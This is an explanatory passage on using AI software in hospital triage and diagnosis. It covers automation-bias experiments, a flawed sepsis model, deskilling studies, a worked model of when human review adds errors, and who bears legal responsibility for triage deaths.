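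An appeal can help only if it finishes while treatment can still work and the patient knows there is something to appeal. Sarah Meredith learned of the liver score by accident, and people in a waiting room rarely know what triage level the software suggested for them. Under California's ventilator policy, a committee reviews withdrawals automatically, so the review doesn't depend on the patient knowing to ask for it.

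Audits can find failures that clinicians miss at the bedside. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a commercial model for predicting sepsis that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers then checked it on 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that 88 percent of its alerts were false. Clinicians had seen the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not tell how badly the model performed overall.

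### Should a human decide every life-and-death case?

Suppose patient D dies after losing a ventilator to patient B. If a doctor made that decision, D's family can ask the doctor why. The doctor has to give reasons, can admit a mistake and may lose their licence. A program cannot be held accountable in this way. A doctor may also know things that the records leave out, such as that D started breathing more easily an hour ago, or that B once told a relative they never wanted to be on a ventilator. And if D is awake when the decision is made, D can argue with someone who has the power to change it. That matters even if D loses the argument, because a person who may die from a decision has a claim to be heard by whoever makes it.

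Supporters of binding rules can reply that the people who adopted the rule are better placed to answer for it than a tired doctor, because they had time to think and published their reasons. Staff can add the missing facts to the record and recalculate the score. Letting D object may also be unfair to B, who could be unconscious in an ambulance with nobody to speak for them.

The first argument for a rule is that it makes decisions more consistent. Doctors split on about half of the ethical dilemmas that Chandak and colleagues gave them, so if each doctor decides alone, a patient's chance of treatment depends on who is on duty. A rule also works quickly and gives less of an advantage to relatives of staff or to families who know how to complain. It can spare doctors some of the distress of personally choosing which of their patients will die. The Pittsburgh framework gives decisions to a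 triage officer for similar reasons.

Those who want a human to decide can answer that applying a rule consistently helps only if the rule is good. For years, the liver score consistently ranked cancer patients too low. Doctors who judge separately make different mistakes, so the same group is less likely to be disadvantaged every time, unless the doctors share a prejudice. Carrying out a rule that seems wrong for the patient in front of you is also distressing. Speed is a good argument in a crowded emergency department, but a decision to withdraw a ventilator can usually wait an hour for a second opinion.

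Much of this disagreement disappears once a hospital separates facts from priorities. Both sides can accept a doctor who raises D's estimated chance of survival from 0.40 to 0.70 because D improved overnight, and then lets the rule rank the patients again. Overrides are harder to justify when the doctor agrees with the facts but thinks the rule picks the wrong patient, because they replace a public rule with one person's private one. If the doctor's reason would apply equally to similar patients, the hospital should consider changing the rule. A reason that applies only to this patient could well be favouritism. Still, no rule foresees everything, so a hospital might allow such overrides if a second clinician agrees and the hospital audits them later.

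### What clinicians do with wrong advice

A person who approves every decision protects patients only if they notice when the machine is wrong. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested whether physicians notice. They put 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward, with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis and prescribed fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure. The physicians then saw doses that supposedly came from an AI system, and said whether they would stop the system from giving those doses automatically. The researchers had written all the recommendations and made a third of them dangerously high or low.

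The physicians stopped 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations, but also 29 percent of the safe ones. The first figure rises to 92 percent if it includes physicians who asked for a senior opinion, assuming the senior colleague would have rejected the recommendation. Two junior physicians had decided to stop an unsafe recommendation, but the nurse persuaded them to accept it.

These results are fairly good, but the conditions were favourable, because the errors were extreme, nobody was in a hurry, and the physicians knew that the system had not yet been tested prospectively. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced radiologists read 80 percent of mammograms correctly when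 the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82 to 46 percent. Another experiment found that wrong advice did about as much harm when doctors thought it came from a human expert, so the problem is not limited to advice from machines.

A missing warning can also mislead people. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71 percent without the prompts and 39 percent with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but the result is worrying for triage, where the software's most dangerous mistake is usually rating a sick patient as stable.

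Neither explanations nor training reliably solves the problem. Festor and colleagues used eye tracking and found that the physicians spent no more time looking at the AI's explanations when its advice was unsafe than when it was safe. In a trial cited by *AI Consilium* (2026), biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. Sánchez describes another trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six cases still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

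Clinicians may not learn to distrust a faulty system from experience either. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians, like other people, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. The researchers had not told participants whether the system had been validated, so many probably assumed it had been.

Ethicists worry most about over-reliance when staff are busy, according to the review *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* In the pathology experiment *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate to the AI's side of an important threshold, 29 times correctly and 38 times wrongly. Time pressure did not make wrong switches more common, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

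Most of these experiments used an AI that was wrong far more often than a good system would be. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of a more accurate tool, whose displayed prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations. In 32 observations, pathologists became less accurate after seeing the AI, and the researchers attributed only 12 of these cases to pathologists adopting an AI error. Automation bias therefore does little damage overall when the AI is rarely wrong, but people are then a weak defence against its few errors.

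### Override rates and alert fatigue

Sánchez warns that a hospital will find it hard to judge its reviewers by how often they override the software. Staff who never override it may be accepting everything without thinking, or they may have an accurate system and straightforward patients. Those who override it constantly may be alert or just dismissing warnings out of habit.

The sepsis model probably caused the same fatigue as too many bedside alarms, because staff got about seven false alerts for each real one. The hospital needs a better model, or a higher alert threshold if it can accept missing even more cases. Telling staff to pay more attention would not fix the problem.

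### Does working with AI erode skill?

If the software fails, nurses have to sort the queue without it, and they may be out of practice. The best evidence on this kind of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible growths in the bowel.

A Polish study covered by Sánchez looked at 19 experienced doctors. They found a precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of examinations in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without AI in the three months afterwards. The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients, but the decline could still reflect other changes at the clinics.

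A Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before using AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI, then to 36.3 percent without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their final rate was no better than their first, so they had neither lost skill nor clearly gained any.

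The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the Norwegian figures for experienced doctors are also compatible with a moderate fall, from 28 to about 23 percent. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was gone. Neither study involved triage, but a hospital could test for the same problem by having nurses assign triage levels without the software for a few shifts each year and comparing the results with earlier ones.

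### Better diagnosis does not settle who comes first

Human review is harder to defend if the machine is better at the task than the reviewer. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system that asks questions, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as the answers arrive. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system was right on 83 percent of 304 very hard simulated cases. Physicians scored 36 percent with textbooks and online references, and 22 percent without them. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent.

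The physicians were generalists, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), and they worked alone, so the study does not show how a team of specialists would have done. It also did not measure patient outcomes. Still, the gap is very large, and an OpenAI model also matched and often outperformed doctors in a series of experiments that included real emergency department cases, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026).

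Adding a doctor to a strong AI system does not necessarily make it better. Sánchez discusses a trial of 50 physicians in which those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning, those without it scored 74 percent, and GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial in which physicians improved with AI, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

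Microsoft's result is a reason to give AI a larger role in diagnosis, but not in deciding whom to treat first. A biopsy, a scan or an autopsy can often confirm a diagnosis. No test could show whether A or B should have had the ventilator, because A would gain more years of life while B's chance of survival would rise more. Even with perfect diagnoses, which would improve the numbers in the table, the hospital would still have to choose between saving lives and saving life-years. It would also need more than a diagnosis to produce those numbers. For a patient with pneumonia, for example, it would still have to estimate the chances of survival with and without a ventilator.

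### When review adds errors

Suppose a system makes 10 errors in 100 cases. A reviewer checks all 100, corrects 5 of the errors and wrongly reverses 9 of the 90 correct decisions. Errors rise from 10 to 14, not counting any harm from delay.

Let *e* be the share of cases the system gets wrong, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *r* the share of its right calls that the reviewer reverses. Review reduces the number of errors only if *e* × *c* is larger than (1 − *e*) × *r*, which means

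*e* > *r* ÷ (*r* + *c*)

This reviewer corrects half of the system's errors and reverses a tenth of its right calls, so review reduces errors only if the system is wrong in more than about 17 percent of cases (0.1 ÷ 0.6). Review would help with a system that is wrong in 20 percent of cases but do harm with one that is wrong in 10 percent. In 100 cases at the 10 percent rate, the reviewer would correct 5 of the 10 errors, and could reverse no more than 5 of the 90 right calls to break even.

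The physicians in the intensive care simulation stopped 83 percent of unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of safe ones. At those rates, their threshold is about 26 percent, meaning they stop more unsafe recommendations than safe ones only when more than about 26 percent of all recommendations are unsafe. In the simulation a third were unsafe, so they stopped more bad advice than good. If 10 in 100 had been unsafe, they would have stopped about 8 of those and 26 safe ones. That comparison is too harsh on them, because stopping a safe dose does no harm if the physician's own dose is equally safe. In a choice between two patients, though, there is often no equally good alternative.

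One way to make review worthwhile is to focus it on the kinds of cases the system often gets wrong. Suppose 20 of the 100 cases are doubtful and contain 6 of the 10 errors. The same reviewer, with the same skill, checks only those 20 and spends three minutes on each.

| | No review | Review of all 100 | Review of the 20 doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Right calls reversed | 0 | 9 | 1.4 |
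| Errors remaining | 10 | 14 | 8.4 |
| Reviewer's time | None | 5 hours | 1 hour |

Reviewing only the doubtful cases leaves fewer errors and takes a fifth of the time. But this works only if the system, or a second program, can identify those cases. The four errors among the other cases go unnoticed until somebody audits the results.

The type of error matters as well as the number. Suppose the reviewer's 5 corrections are emergencies that the system ranked too low, and the 9 wrong reversals only move patients up unnecessarily. For a hospital that considers a miss 19 times as bad as a false alarm, reviewing all 100 cases then avoids harm equal to 95 false alarms and adds harm equal to 9. If the 9 reversals move real emergencies down, review does more harm than good. A hospital could therefore let a single nurse raise a patient's level but require a second opinion to lower it. This would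 not work when patients compete for the last ventilator, because moving one patient up always moves another down.

Review is also more useful when the reviewer has information that the system lacks. A nurse who examines the patient adds information, while a doctor in an office who reads the same record as the software mostly adds a second opinion. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* suggests that clinicians assess the patient independently before they see the AI's output, and pause for a "time-out" when the output conflicts with what they see at the bedside. This is sensible but not a guarantee, since the pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* had already made their own estimates and still gave up 38 correct ones.

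The choice of reviewer may matter too. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of collapsed lungs on chest images, found that junior doctors gain the most from correct AI alerts and lose the most from incorrect ones. But emergency specialists also improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases when they used AI, so seniority alone does not make someone a good judge of the AI's output.

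A hospital can measure *c* and *r* before it relies on review. It could take past cases with known outcomes, insert some wrong recommendations among the right ones, and record which ones reviewers override when they have their usual amount of time. Studying only real overrides would miss the errors that reviewers accepted. The reviewer in the example overrides 14 cases in 100 and may look vigilant, but 9 of those 14 overrides are wrong.

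### Who answers for a death?

Suppose a man with sepsis dies in the waiting room after the software puts him in level 4 and the nurse accepts this, or after the software recommends level 2 and the nurse changes it to level 4. Sánchez explains that the nurse's legal position is uncertain in many such cases, because negligence law compares clinicians with the customary standard of care, and using AI is not yet customary. Clinicians may be liable for following a wrong recommendation, and also for rejecting a right one and so disregarding available information.

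Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article by Daniel Sokol, who reports that England's health service is facing its first negligence claims that name AI as a possible factor. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, has received referrals about doctors' misuse of AI.

The two deaths may look different afterwards even if the nurse was equally careful in both. A nurse who overrides a correct recommendation leaves a record of rejecting a clear warning, while one who follows a wrong recommendation can cite the software. A nurse who fears blame therefore has a reason to follow the machine, which would make human review less useful. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention* (2026) notes that nurses may have to decide whether to rely on or override an AI's output while remaining accountable for the final triage decision.

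Sokol advises that clinicians should be able to give a reason for accepting or rejecting a recommendation, other than that the system made it, and should record that reason. But if the software requires a reason only for overrides, accepting is quicker than overriding. Writing a reason for every acceptance would take 50 minutes per 100 patients, at 30 seconds each, so a hospital might instead ask for reasons for a random sample of acceptances.

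It is fair to hold people responsible for what they had the power and time to prevent. The nurse should answer for ignoring a patient who was visibly struggling to breathe, whatever the screen showed. If the signs were subtle and the nurse had three minutes, more of the responsibility belongs to the hospital, which chose the software, its thresholds and the number of nurses on the shift. The manufacturer should answer for a defect that it knew about or should have found. A hospital that requires a nurse to approve every recommendation, but leaves no time to check any of them, is holding the nurse responsible for errors the nurse could not prevent.

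An override can also harm other patients in the queue. If a nurse moves one patient up without good reason, another may die during the longer wait. That patient's triage level may have been correct, so an investigation that looks only at their record would miss the cause. To find it, the hospital would need a record of the whole queue and every change to it.

Some people will die even when the predictions are accurate and the triage officer applies the rule correctly. If the rule is to save the most lives, B gets the ventilator and C will almost certainly die. Blaming the officer would make little sense. The body that adopted the rule owes C's family an explanation, and it can give one only if it made the choice openly and did not leave it to a programmer.
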